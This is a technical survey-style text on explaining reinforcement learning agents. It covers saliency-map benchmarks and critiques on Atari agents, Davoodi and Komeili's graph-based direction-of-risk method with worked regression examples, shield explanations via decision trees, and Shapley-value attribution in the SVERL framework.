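SARFA is specific to actions, but gradients, integrated gradients and blurring work on any output of a network. To rank features by their influence on a cost or a risk, one can train a second critic for it:

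1. Define a signal c, for instance 1 when the car runs out of fuel and 0 otherwise.
2. Train a network C(s) to predict the discounted future sum of c under the agent's policy.
3. Differentiate C with respect to each feature, integrate its gradient from a baseline, or blur a patch and compute ½(C(s) − C(s′))².

The critic maps of Greydanus and colleagues are the special case in which c is the reward.

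If C were exact in every state, its gradient would give the effect of a small change to the feature in the world, with the agent observing the change. But training only makes C's values accurate, and accurate values don't guarantee accurate slopes. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a perfect critic changes its predictions by at most 0.01 and its slope by up to 10. Trained networks are usually smoother than this, but the training objective doesn't rule out smaller errors of the same kind.

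Correlated features cause a more practical problem. Suppose the driving agent always sets off with 40 litres, burns 0.1 litres per kilometre, and also observes the distance since the last fill-up. In all its training data, the fuel left equals 40 − 0.1 × distance. A critic that uses only the distance can predict the risk of running out of fuel as well as one that uses the fuel level. The distance-only critic's gradient for fuel is zero, and its estimate won't reflect the higher risk if the tank leaks.

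A saliency map of a risk critic explains the network's estimate and can show, for example, that the estimate does not depend on the fuel gauge. To find out what would happen with less fuel, one must lower the fuel level, such as in a simulator, and run the policy from there.

### Benchmarks on Atari agents

Choosing the objective takes care even when an agent has no separate critic. Many agents, including the widely used deep Q-network (DQN), output only Q-values. Each Q-value is the sum of the state value V(s) and the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual play. A feature can matter a lot for the state value but not for the advantage, or vice versa.

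Huber, Limmer and André (2021) included this distinction in their tests in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five methods on 1,000 states from each game. The methods were the blur method, SARFA, LIME, occlusion (which covers a square patch and measures how the chosen action's Q-value changes) and RISE (which covers random parts of the screen many times and averages the results).

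One sanity check replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change a lot. Most maps did, but the blur method's map changed comparatively little when only the output layer was random. Huber and colleagues traced this to its formula, which counts changes in all actions. The problem largely went away when they scored only the chosen action, which supports Puri and colleagues' earlier criticism.

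The other test measured how well a map finds the pixels that the output depends on. It starts with a completely hidden screen and uncovers about 1.2% of the pixels at a time, beginning with those that the map ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the output for the original action recovers quickly, and the area under the curve is large. Huber and colleagues ran this test on Q-values, as a measure of the state's value, and on advantages. They filled the hidden pixels either with black or with random colours. The averages for Ms. Pac-Man were:

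| Output and fill | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, random colours | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, random colours | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

With a black fill, occlusion was best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage. One visible reason is that every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the points display, which helps to predict the value of the state. With random colours, both occlusion and SARFA did worse than a map of random numbers. This reversed when the fill used by the methods themselves was changed. With a noise-based SARFA, the advantage score for random colours rose to 1.12, while its performance with black fell to about the level of a random map. The results also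 varied greatly between states (the 3.08 in the table has a standard deviation of 3.2) and between games. In Breakout, LIME did best on most measures.

No method did well throughout, although Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find good ones. A high score in this test partly means that the method and the test hide pixels in the same way. Huber and colleagues' appendix gives SARFA's K as the divergence D itself instead of 1/(1 + D), which would reward the changes that SARFA is supposed to penalise. If this is more than a misprint, they tested a different formula.

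A later comparison has a similar but more serious problem. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network, VisionMask, to produce the map. They trained it mainly so that the agent would still choose the same action when it saw only the highlighted region, with a constant colour elsewhere. On Super Mario Bros and three Atari games, VisionMask had the best insertion scores of the five methods compared. In Ms. Pac-Man it scored 0.63, against 0.46 for RISE, 0.38 for LIME, 0.16 for SARFA and 0.14 for the blur method.

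This is an improvement if the aim is to find a region that is enough to reproduce the action. But Zuo and colleagues measured fidelity with the same screen masking they had used in training, so VisionMask had been trained for that test and the other methods hadn't. SARFA's poor result here is compatible with its good result with black fill in the earlier benchmark, since the agents, outputs and fills were all different.

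### Testing claims read off saliency maps

These benchmarks test whether certain pixels affect an output. People who use saliency maps usually want to claim more, such as that the agent has learned to aim at gaps in a wall. Atrey and colleagues found 46 such claims about agents in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with any further experimental evidence.

They then tested three hypotheses of their own, using versions of Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, that let them set the game's state directly. They argued that if the agent has learned a concept, the saliency should follow that concept when it moves. They used gradient maps, blur maps and maps made by masking whole objects.

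The Breakout hypothesis was that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel through the bricks and aims the ball at it. In the original frame, the tunnel was bright on the saliency map. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel's saliency fell when it moved left and rose when it moved right. Mirroring the bricks, or the bricks together with the ball and paddle, didn't preserve the pattern either. So the saliency depended on the tunnel's location, and the map was not evidence of a general ability to aim at tunnels.

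In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used it to guide its route. The researchers tried freezing the score display, resetting it to zero intermittently, replacing it with random numbers, and making it count down from 3,000. All four changes reduced the reward, usually because the agent died early, but the score's saliency stayed close to its original pattern over time. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27.

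The last hypothesis, which had seemed true to people watching the maps, was that enemies become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the enemies closer or further away. They found practically no relationship between distance and saliency, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five enemies.

They concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but not for confirming them. The experiments support this, although they don't show that the maps were wrong about the network. In the Amidar test, the map correctly marked the score as important, since changing it hurt the agent's performance, but the map couldn't show how the agent used the score. The Breakout agent may have responded to tunnels only in some places, in which case the map was accurate and the mistake was to infer from it that the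 agent had a general concept of tunnels. Whether a saliency score also measures causal importance depends on further conditions, such as whether the features affect one another.

Huber and colleagues replied that both the hypotheses and the tests relied on people inspecting maps, and they offered their benchmark as a computational alternative. The benchmark makes comparisons more objective, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because uncovering pixels can't test a claim about tunnels or enemies.

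Beylier, Selder and colleagues responded more directly in November 2025 with *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average over 50 inputs. They call an object's share of the saliency the agent's attention to it, and track these shares throughout training. They then compare agents trained under different conditions, check the differences against the agents' behaviour, and repeat the analysis with other saliency methods.

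The researchers trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, bricks took up about 60% of the attention of agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action values, but only about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. This suggests that changing the bricks should harm the DQN and QR-DQN agents much more. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

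The replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse in training, was part of the cause. Larger buffers raised attention to the bricks from about 25% to 60%, and DQN agents with smaller buffers were more robust to the new colours. The effect on robustness was weaker for QR-DQN.

Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with two balls, only one of which affected the reward. The agents still paid some attention to the useless ball. In trials where they could reach only one ball, they usually went for the one they attended to more, but sometimes for the other. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences.

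This is much better evidence than a striking frame, because the behaviour could have contradicted the maps. The main saliency method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among its neurons, layer by layer, back to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues had criticised this method because it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, which is a drawback when comparing networks. But the main Atari and Pong findings also held with gradients, gradients averaged over noisy inputs, and blurring.

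In one experiment with named inputs, a simulated arm with 26 muscles had to press the button whose colour appeared on a display, using vision and readings of its own joints and muscles. Agents relied more on the body readings than on vision, perhaps because the buttons never moved. Agents trained with moving buttons attended significantly more to the buttons. They also scored far worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in attention. Moving the buttons after training would test more directly whether the original agents had memorised the positions.

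The recolouring experiment shows that the agents depended on how the bricks looked, which is a weaker claim than the one about tunnels that Atrey and colleagues tested. The attention shares are global scores, averaged over 50 inputs, so they may not hold for the frame that a user wants explained.

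## Finding the direction in which risk or another objective rises

The 2021 method of Davoodi and Komeili uses a log of past moves to find which states can follow the present one, then measures how risk varies among them. This gives a vector g, the direction of risk, with one number per state feature. If g is (0.35, 0.15) for position and velocity, risk rises when either rises, and position ranks first. The method needs neither a risk critic nor access to the agent's network.

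### From a log of moves to a ranking

1. Log transitions. Record the state before and after every action, and note the fatal failures. Any agent can produce the log, including a half-trained or random one.
2. Merge similar states. States within a distance ε of each other become one node of a graph. An arrow joins two nodes if the log contains a move from one to the other.
3. Mark the risky nodes. Start with the fatal ones, then work backwards to the nodes from which every known course of action ends in a fatal one. Davoodi and Komeili call these supercritical.
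4. Collect the nodes within reach. Start at the current state's node and follow the arrows for up to n steps.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts from a node's features whether it is risky.
6. Read off the weights. They form the vector g, and sorting them by absolute value gives the ranking.

A car travelling at 30 metres per second, five metres from a wall, is in a supercritical state because it hasn't crashed yet but can't brake in time. However, the graph contains only what has already happened, so if every driver in the log who reached a node carried on and crashed, the method will mark that node as supercritical, even if braking hard would have worked.

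If the objective can take more than two values, such as a probability or an amount of fuel, the user labels each node with its value and fits a linear regression in step 5 instead of a classifier.

The linear fit resembles LIME's, but it uses neighbouring states from the log that lie within n steps of the present, and g describes the risk of those states rather than the output of the agent's network.

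### A worked example

Let the state have two features, position x and velocity v. Four nodes are within reach, and the objective is a graded risk between 0 and 1.

| x | v | Risk | Risk according to the fitted line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

The average risk is 0.8 where x = 1 and 0.1 where x = −1. The average rises by 0.7 as x rises by 2, so the weight of x is 0.7 / 2 = 0.35. The average is 0.6 where v = 1 and 0.3 where v = −1, so the weight of v is 0.15. The fitted line, 0.45 + 0.35x + 0.15v, is within 0.05 of the risk in every state. The position x ranks first because its weight is larger.

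A yes-or-no risk gives a cruder result. Suppose we fit the labels 0 and 1 by regression. If only the last node counts as risky, x and v each get a weight of 0.25, so they tie. If both nodes with x = 1 count as risky, x gets 0.5 and v gets 0.

If we measure velocity in a unit ten times as large, v becomes 0.1 or −0.1 and its weight becomes 1.5. The weight of x is still 0.35, so v now ranks above x, although only the unit has changed. The usual remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its feature, which gives 0.35 for x and 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 for v, as before. *Suggested guidelines in reporting results from mediation analysis, standardized or unstandardized?* recommends standardised coefficients of this kind for finding the strongest of several predictors.

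Standardising has drawn objections. *Sampling and sensitivity analyses tools (SaSAT) for computational modelling* points out that one standard deviation of one variable need not be comparable with one of another. *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* quotes the objection that it is "nonsense to standardize dummy regressors". Dummy regressors are variables that are always 0 or 1, like Lunar Lander's two leg sensors.

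The ranking also depends on which states the standard deviation covers. Suppose that across the whole log it is 2 for x and 1 for v in the new unit. The scores are then 0.7 and 1.5, so velocity ranks first. If it covers only the nodes within reach, position ranks first. The nodes within reach seem the better choice for a local explanation, because they show how much each feature can vary in the next n steps.

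Units also affect the graph, because ε is a distance in feature space. With v at ±0.1 and ε = 0.3, two states that differ only in velocity are 0.2 apart and merge into one node. Velocity then drops out of the analysis, even though it had the largest raw weight earlier. The features therefore need a common scale before step 2, since rescaling the final weights can't restore a feature lost in the merge.

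Finally, suppose that a wall makes both states with x = 1 unreachable. The other two have risks 0 and 0.2, so the weight of v is 0.1. Position is the same in both, so any weight for it fits equally well if the constant term is adjusted to match. We therefore can't tell from these data whether position matters, but many regression programs will print a weight of 0, which can be misread as a finding that it doesn't. The same problem arises if features always move together. If only (−1, −1) and (1, 1) are reachable, every pair of weights that adds up to 0.5 fits perfectly, and either feature can rank first.

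### Choosing ε and n

Suppose the log contains a move from A to B in one run and a move from B′ to C in another. If B and B′ merge, the graph has a path from A to C that no agent took and that may be impossible. A large ε creates many such paths. A very small ε leaves nearly every state in its own node, so the graph splits into separate runs, and each state leads only to the states that followed it in its run.

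Three of Davoodi and Komeili's experiments lie at very different points on this scale:

| Experiment | ε | Entries in the log | Nodes | Entries per node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map with lava | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 42 | about 24,000 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.1 | about 400,000 | about 4,000 | about 100 |
| Intensive-care records | 0.2 | about 270,000 | about 170,000 | 1.6 |

The lava map is a grid, so identical positions recur constantly and merging them loses no information. Each hospital state has 47 features, and two patients rarely have similar values for all of them.

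The horizon n has to be long enough to reach some danger, or there is nothing to fit. Davoodi and Komeili kept it at 6 for Bipedal Walker because the search can grow exponentially with depth. A long horizon can also make the fit misleading. Suppose a craft crashes at a tilt of −2 (left) or 2 (right), each move changes the tilt by at most 1, and the tilt is now 1. With n = 1 the craft can reach tilts of 0, 1 and 2, where the risks are 0, 0 and 1, and the weight of tilt is 0.5. With n = 2 it can also reach −1, and the weight falls to 0.3. With n = 3 it can also reach the crash on the left, which cancels the effect of the one on the right, and the weight is 0. Davoodi and Komeili leave the case of several distinct areas of risk to future work.

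A step in the graph can cover several actions if consecutive states fall into one node. Merging states can also create false paths, which can make a danger look closer than it is.

### Actionable features

Some features get large weights even though nobody can act on them. Davoodi and Komeili want the features to be actionable, which roughly means that changing one is a sensible way to change the risk. Height in Lunar Lander isn't actionable. Crashes always happen on the ground, within a narrow range of heights, so low nodes tend to be risky, but a craft has to get low to land.

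On the lava map, the agent observes the terrain of the 25 tiles in front of and beside it. A weight for one of these features would amount to advice to make that tile less like lava and more like wall. Davoodi and Komeili therefore replaced the tile features with the agent's x and y coordinates relative to where it started.

Bipedal Walker, in which a two-legged robot has to walk without falling, has 24 features. Ten are readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to the ground in several directions. The lidar readings had some of the largest weights in g, but Davoodi and Komeili found them unhelpful for explaining why the robot falls. They left the user to pick out the useful features, since users normally understand the environment well enough to do so.

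That is reasonable in practice, but it makes the ranking harder to test. A user who discards the top entries because they make no sense, and keeps the hip angles because they do, will tend to get the explanation they already expected. Deciding which features are actionable before computing g would avoid this.

### Bipedal Walker and Lunar Lander

For both tasks, Davoodi and Komeili built the graph from the training runs of an agent that used TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as motor torques. They then compared a "bad", a "better" and a "good" agent, trained for about 130,000, 320,000 and 700,000 epochs on Bipedal Walker and about 10,000, 23,000 and 350,000 on Lunar Lander. In runs that didn't end in a fatal failure, they counted the steps to the nearest risky node at each moment, up to a maximum of 6 for the walker and 10 for the lander.

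They report a noticeable difference between the agents in both tasks. This is some evidence that the risky nodes are in the right places, but it tests the graph, not the ranking, because counting steps doesn't involve g. An agent could also score well by entering a region missing from the log, since the graph has no recorded path from there to danger and can't distinguish a safe region from an unexplored one.

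Davoodi and Komeili plotted the direction g as a strip of colour, with a column for each moment of a run and a row for each feature. In a 1,000-step run of the bad walker, the direction stayed much the same. They concluded from the weights of the hip angles that the robot's posture made it likely to fall backwards. They may well be right, but this was one of the runs that didn't end in a fall, so they had no fall to check the prediction against.

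The lander's strip is more convincing. About 300 of the graph's 4,000 nodes were supercritical, and the run lasted 192 steps. For part of the run, the direction of risk reversed almost completely. Davoodi and Komeili attribute this to a change of tilt, since a leaning craft is in danger of tipping further toward the side it already leans to. A sign change that matches the physics is a good reason to take g seriously as a local quantity. The evidence would be stronger with numbers, such as how often the sign for tilt agreed with the side on which the craft was leaning.

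### The lava map

The third test compares the method with LIME on a small map of open tiles, walls and lava. The log came from an agent that moved at random. The search found no risky node within 3 steps of the starting position, or with longer horizons up to 10 steps, so there was no direction of risk.

For LIME, Davoodi and Komeili shifted each coordinate separately by up to three tiles, dropped the copies that landed inside a wall, and labelled the rest 1 for lava and 0 for anything else. The result was (53.74, 0), meaning that risk rises to the right. The 53.74 can't be the change in risk per tile, because the labels only run from 0 to 1. There is lava to the right, but walls stand between it and the agent, so the agent can't move that way.

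"Safe for now" is the better answer for someone asking about present danger, but this result supports the method only for considering reachable tiles. LIME gave the wrong answer because of the copies it was given, and the same linear fit would also have found no lava if restricted to reachable tiles. This map doesn't test how well a set of weights ranks several features, because the method returned no weights.

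An empty result also doesn't show why the state is safe. An engineer planning to remove a wall would want to know about the lava behind it, so LIME's answer is more useful in this case.

### The intensive-care records

For patients with sepsis, Davoodi and Komeili used the MIMIC-III database, which describes each patient's condition in four-hour intervals. Patients in the same condition may live or die, so a yes-or-no risk would not do. They started each node s with

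R₀(s) = 0.5 + (deaths at s) / (2 × records merged into s)

if anyone died there, and 0 otherwise. They then updated every node 50 times by

Rᵢ₊₁(s) = 0.99 × Rᵢ(s) + 0.01 × √(average of Rᵢ(k)² over all recorded moves from s to a next node k)

Starting the fatal nodes at 0.5 or more keeps the signal from dying out as it spreads. Squaring gives dangerous successors extra weight. For example, two equally common moves to nodes with risks 0 and 1 contribute 0.71 to the second term, rather than the 0.5 that a plain average would give. The result is a useful index but not a probability of death.

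With these settings the risk doesn't spread far. In a chain where each node has one successor and the last is a death with risk 1, the risk after 50 updates is 0.39 one interval before the death, 0.09 two intervals before and 0.01 three intervals (12 hours) before. Much of the graph must consist of such chains, since the average node holds only 1.6 records.

Davoodi and Komeili plotted the index for two patients, one who recovered and one whose risk was visibly raised before death. But if a patient's own record was used to build the graph, the curve would rise before death anyway, because the risk spreads backwards from that death. Davoodi and Komeili say that they had no robust way to prove the result valid, and that ethical concerns may rule out testing the direction of risk on real patients.

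The risk estimate, at least, can be tested on held-out patients. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) did so with the same database in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. A medical dead-end is a condition from which the patient will die whatever the treatment, the same idea as a supercritical state. The researchers trained a network with a reward of −1 for death, 0 for everything else and no discounting. If the network is exact, the negative of a treatment's value is the lowest probability of death that any later treatment could achieve, which is 1 in a dead-end. A second network estimated whether recovery was still possible.

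Fatemi and colleagues held back 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died for testing. A red flag lasted more than eight hours in 32.6% of those who died and 0.5% of the survivors. The threshold was an estimated risk of only 0.25, so many of the flagged patients were in serious danger but not necessarily beyond help. This is still far better evidence than two curves. Fatemi and colleagues did not study how their estimates depend on individual features. Using their estimate as the objective in Davoodi and Komeili's regression would give a ranking based on a tested risk estimate, although the ranking itself would remain untested.

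### What the weights measure

A weight in g measures how risk and a feature vary together among the states within reach. Risk may rise with the feature because the feature causes it, or because something else causes both. Height in Lunar Lander is a mild example of this. A feature can also get a large weight even if it is unrelated to the risk.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two features, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the quantity of interest and d is an unrelated disturbance. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ predicts s exactly. The weights are 1 and −1, so the two features rank equally, although x₂ by itself carries no information about s. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to cancel the disturbance in x₁.

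For an agent, s might be a robot's true tilt and d a known error in its tilt sensor. Risk depends on the reading minus the error. If the error grows, the reading changes with it and the robot is as safe as before, yet the error ranks as high as the reading. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure normally varies with age, a model may need to correct for age, which gives age a weight. With 47 health features, the intensive-care records could easily contain several such cases.

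*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses examples like these to refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. The warning is fair for g, which is appealing because anyone can read a list of weights. How serious the problem is depends on how g is used. Anyone estimating risk from the readings needs the suppressor, so it's useful to see it ranked, but changing it won't lower the risk.

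A partial defence is that the weights come from states that occurred, so the correlations among the features are at least those of the environment. But Davoodi and Komeili did not measure a true influence to compare with g, which they could have done by tilting the simulated lander a little further, letting it fly on and counting the crashes. They also did not compare g with a saliency map or with the gradient of a crash critic, so it isn't known whether the graph ranks features better than these simpler methods do, or in which tasks.

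*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses linear weights for a different purpose. The method computes a failure score from features inside the network that controls a robot, and then splits the score exactly into

weight × (present value − average value in successful runs)

for each feature. In the worked example above, let the averages be 0 and the present state be x = 0.2, v = 1. Position contributes 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07 and velocity 0.15, so velocity ranks first in spite of its smaller weight. Changing the unit of velocity makes no difference, because 1.5 × 0.1 is also 0.15. These contributions show why the score is high now, while g shows what would push it higher.

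In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the largest contributions showed that the network's signal for closing the gripper turned on before its signal for the bowl being within reach. Unlike g, this result describes that particular network. But the weights still come from a linear fit, so splitting the score exactly does not remove suppressors.

### The situation or the choice

The method doesn't take the agent into account, so g can't explain why two agents head in different directions. In the worked example, an agent heading for (−1, −1), where the risk is 0, gets the same g, (0.35, 0.15), as an agent heading for (1, 1), where the risk is 1.

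One response is to combine g with each agent's move. If both agents start from (0, 0), the cautious agent's move changes the fitted risk by −0.35 − 0.15 = −0.5, and the reckless agent's changes it by +0.5. Position accounts for most of the change in both cases. This distinguishes the agents without access to their networks. It shows how their moves affect the risk, but doesn't explain why they made them.

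One could also count only the states that the agent is likely to visit. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) does something similar for counterfactual explanations, which describe a state in which the agent would have acted differently. It searches for such states by following sequences of actions from the current state, and prefers sequences that are short, that reliably produce the desired action, and that the agent itself would probably take. In the paper's example, an agent could open a door with a red or a blue key. If the agent strongly prefers the blue key, an explanation that begins "had it picked up the red key" misrepresents how the agent behaves.

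In a test with 121 people, those who saw the RACCER explanations predicted the agent's actions with 76.19% accuracy, against 70.94% for those who saw explanations that ignored reachability. But when asked to choose between an agent that preferred cheap routes and one that preferred fast routes, the RACCER group was right only 53.17% of the time, against 58.62% for the other group, a difference that was not significant. So taking the agent's habits into account did not measurably help people tell the agents apart, which is the benefit one would hope for here.

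Suppose we apply this idea to g for a careful agent that never goes near x = 1. If we leave out the states it avoids, position no longer varies and drops out of the ranking, just as it did behind the wall. The better the agent is at avoiding a danger, the less the explanation will include about it. The version that ignores the agent is therefore more useful to someone who has to take over the controls or is deciding whether to change the policy.

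A less drastic change is to keep all the states within reach but define risk by what this agent would do from each one. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) trains a risk critic this way for one fixed policy, without looking inside the policy. In its tests, the error in estimated risk was below 33.5%. Its explanations show the risk of each action and don't rank features, but the same critic could supply the objective for the regression. Two agents in the same state could then get different vectors, because a state that one handles well may be deadly for the other.

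Explaining why an agent did one thing and not another requires comparing courses of action. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) also uses a model of transitions, but to simulate both the agent's policy and an alternative the user proposes. The user might ask, for instance, why the agent goes up and then right instead of right and then up. The program reports the consequences that occur under only one of the two policies, such as ending up next to a monster. In a pilot survey of 82 people, participants tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action. The method explains choices by their consequences and does not rank state features.

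### Exact risk and decision trees

The most recent work on the same problem, *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), does not use linear weights. It explains shields, which are programs that block an agent's actions when they are too risky. The method uses a complete model of the environment, including all transition probabilities, to compute the risk of each state as the lowest probability of a safety violation that any policy could achieve. Like g, this risk does not depend on the agent.

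The user sets a limit for acceptable risk. A state is safe if every action stays within the limit, critical if only some do, dangerous if none does, and unsafe if the violation has already happened. "Dangerous" is much broader than "supercritical", since with a limit of 7.5%, a state is dangerous even if its least risky action has an 8% risk.

A decision tree then sorts the states into the four groups by their features. In the driving example, a state is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. A smaller tree shows that in critical states the shield allows only braking if the obstacle is within 5 metres, and also allows keeping the present speed if the obstacle is farther away. The user can also see the most likely sequences of events that lead from a blocked action to a violation.

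Trees avoid two of the problems in the worked examples. A test such as "is v above 0?" sorts the states in the same way whatever the unit of v, so rescaling a feature can't change the tree. A tree can also test both ends of a range, so it can represent a craft that is in danger when it tilts too far either way, where a single weight would cancel to zero. However, a tree gives no score for each feature, and if two features always move together, it may use either of them.

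The trees are compact. For a three-lane motorway with variable speed, the shield is a table of 232,216 entries. The tree for the risk groups has 57 nodes, and those for the allowed actions have about 45 on average. Rieder and colleagues judged the explanations by the size of the trees and have yet to test them on people. They also needed the full model. Such a model exists for a grid or a simplified motorway, but for a patient with sepsis there is only a log like the one Davoodi and Komeili used.

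## Shapley values: influence as the effect of hiding a feature

When two features carry the same information, a linear fit or a decision tree can give either of them all the credit. Hiding features one at a time can give neither any credit. Suppose a car at a junction can work out its turn from either the arrow on a road sign or the distance printed below it. If we hide only one of them, the car uses the other and still turns correctly. Both features therefore score 0, although the car may take the wrong turn if we hide both.

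Shapley values avoid this by hiding features in every possible combination. The scores are in the units of the objective, so measuring velocity in a different unit doesn't change them.

### The formula and its four axioms

Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn something together and have to divide it. A characteristic function v gives the amount that each subset of players would earn. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a parliament has 100 members: 49 from party A, 49 from party B and 2 from party C. The value of v is 1 for a group of parties that can pass a law and 0 for any other group. Any two parties can pass a law together, but no party can do it alone.

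If the parties join in a random order, the second to join turns a defeat into a victory, and the other two change nothing. Each party has a one-in-three chance of being second, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has only two seats.

For n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every subset C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of players in C. The second bracket is what i adds by joining C. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. With only two players, the formula becomes

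φ₁ = ½ × [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

where ∅ is the empty set. To explain an agent, we treat the feature values in one state as the players, and v(C) is the objective when the agent knows only the features in C.

Shapley proved that this is the only way of dividing the credit that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between v with all features known and v with none known.
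- Linearity: if the objective is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- Nullity: a feature that adds nothing to any subset scores 0.

Linearity is useful when a user cares about several quantities. After computing scores for crash risk and for fuel use, the user can combine them with any weights without recomputing them.

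Nullity does not follow from the other three conditions, although Beechey and colleagues remark that it does. Dividing the total equally among all the features meets those three conditions but gives a useless feature the same share as a decisive one. The paper's results still hold because it imposes all four conditions.

### Three games for an agent

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) introduced the SVERL framework in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, and their 2025 paper extended it to cover behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Each of the three needs its own characteristic function. These functions are hard to define because a trained policy requires a complete state and does not determine what the agent would do if it had only some of the features.

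One could train a new agent for each subset of features. But the new agents would be solving a different problem, and if the original was a poor player, they might not resemble it at all. One could also put a special value in place of the hidden feature, but the original network never learned what that value means. Beechey and colleagues instead average over the states that the agent actually visits:

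1. For behaviour, take all the states that share the known feature values, weight them by how often the agent visits them, and average the probability of the action in question. This average is v(C).
2. For outcomes, let the agent act on these averaged probabilities whenever it is in the state being explained, and on its normal policy everywhere else. Its expected return from that state is v(C).
3. For predictions, average the estimates of the return over the same states, leaving the policy as it is.

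In symbols, the first is v(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) × π(s′, a), where π(s′, a) is the probability of action a in state s′, and p(s′ | s_C) is the probability that the agent is in s′ given the known values s_C. For continuous actions, such as a motor torque, the average action replaces the action probability.

The argument for this choice is that, among all policies that use only the known features, the averaged one is closest to the original in mean squared error. It therefore imitates the agent well, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a sensor failed. A broken sensor still sends some number to the network, perhaps a constant 0, and the agent might respond to that number very differently from the averaged policy.

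An L-shaped corridor from the 2025 paper shows how the game for outcomes works. The agent starts in cell 1 or cell 2 with equal probability. Cell 2 is east of cell 1, and cell 3, cell 4 and the goal lie in that order north of cell 2. Each move subtracts 1 from the agent's total reward, reaching the goal adds 10, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. The best policy goes east from cell 1 and north from the others, so the agent makes one seventh of its moves in cell 1 and two sevenths in each of the other three.

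If the agent is in cell 1 and we hide both coordinates, it goes east with a probability of only 1/7. It needs seven tries on average to get out, and its expected return falls from 6 to 0. If it knows the y-coordinate, it could be in cell 1 or cell 2, so it goes east a third of the time and gets 4. The x-coordinate identifies cell 1 and restores the full return of 6. The scores are therefore

x: ½ × (6 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 4) = 4

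y: ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 6) = 2

In cell 2, the y-coordinate scores −0.17. An agent that knows only this coordinate assigns a higher probability to being in cell 1, so it goes east, into the wall, a third of the time instead of a seventh. Knowing a feature's true value can therefore lower the return when the other features are hidden.

### The road signs

At the second junction of the road-sign example, the arrow points left and the distance is 2 miles, a state written as (L,2). The return is 9 for a left turn, −1 for a right turn, which leads off the map, and 4 on average for a guess. Beechey and colleagues compare two agents. Agent A follows the arrow and guesses if the arrow is hidden. Agent B can navigate by either the arrow or the distance, and guesses only if both are hidden.

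| Objective and agent | Both known | Arrow only | Distance only | Neither | Score of arrow | Score of distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return, agent A | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Return, agent B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Probability of leaving the map, agent A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Probability of leaving the map, agent B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

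For agent A, the arrow's score for the return is ½ × (9 − 4) + ½ × (9 − 4) = 5. For agent B it is ½ × (9 − 4) + ½ × (9 − 9) = 2.5, because the arrow adds nothing once the agent knows the distance. Despite this score, agent B would lose no points if someone painted over the arrow, since it could still use the distance.

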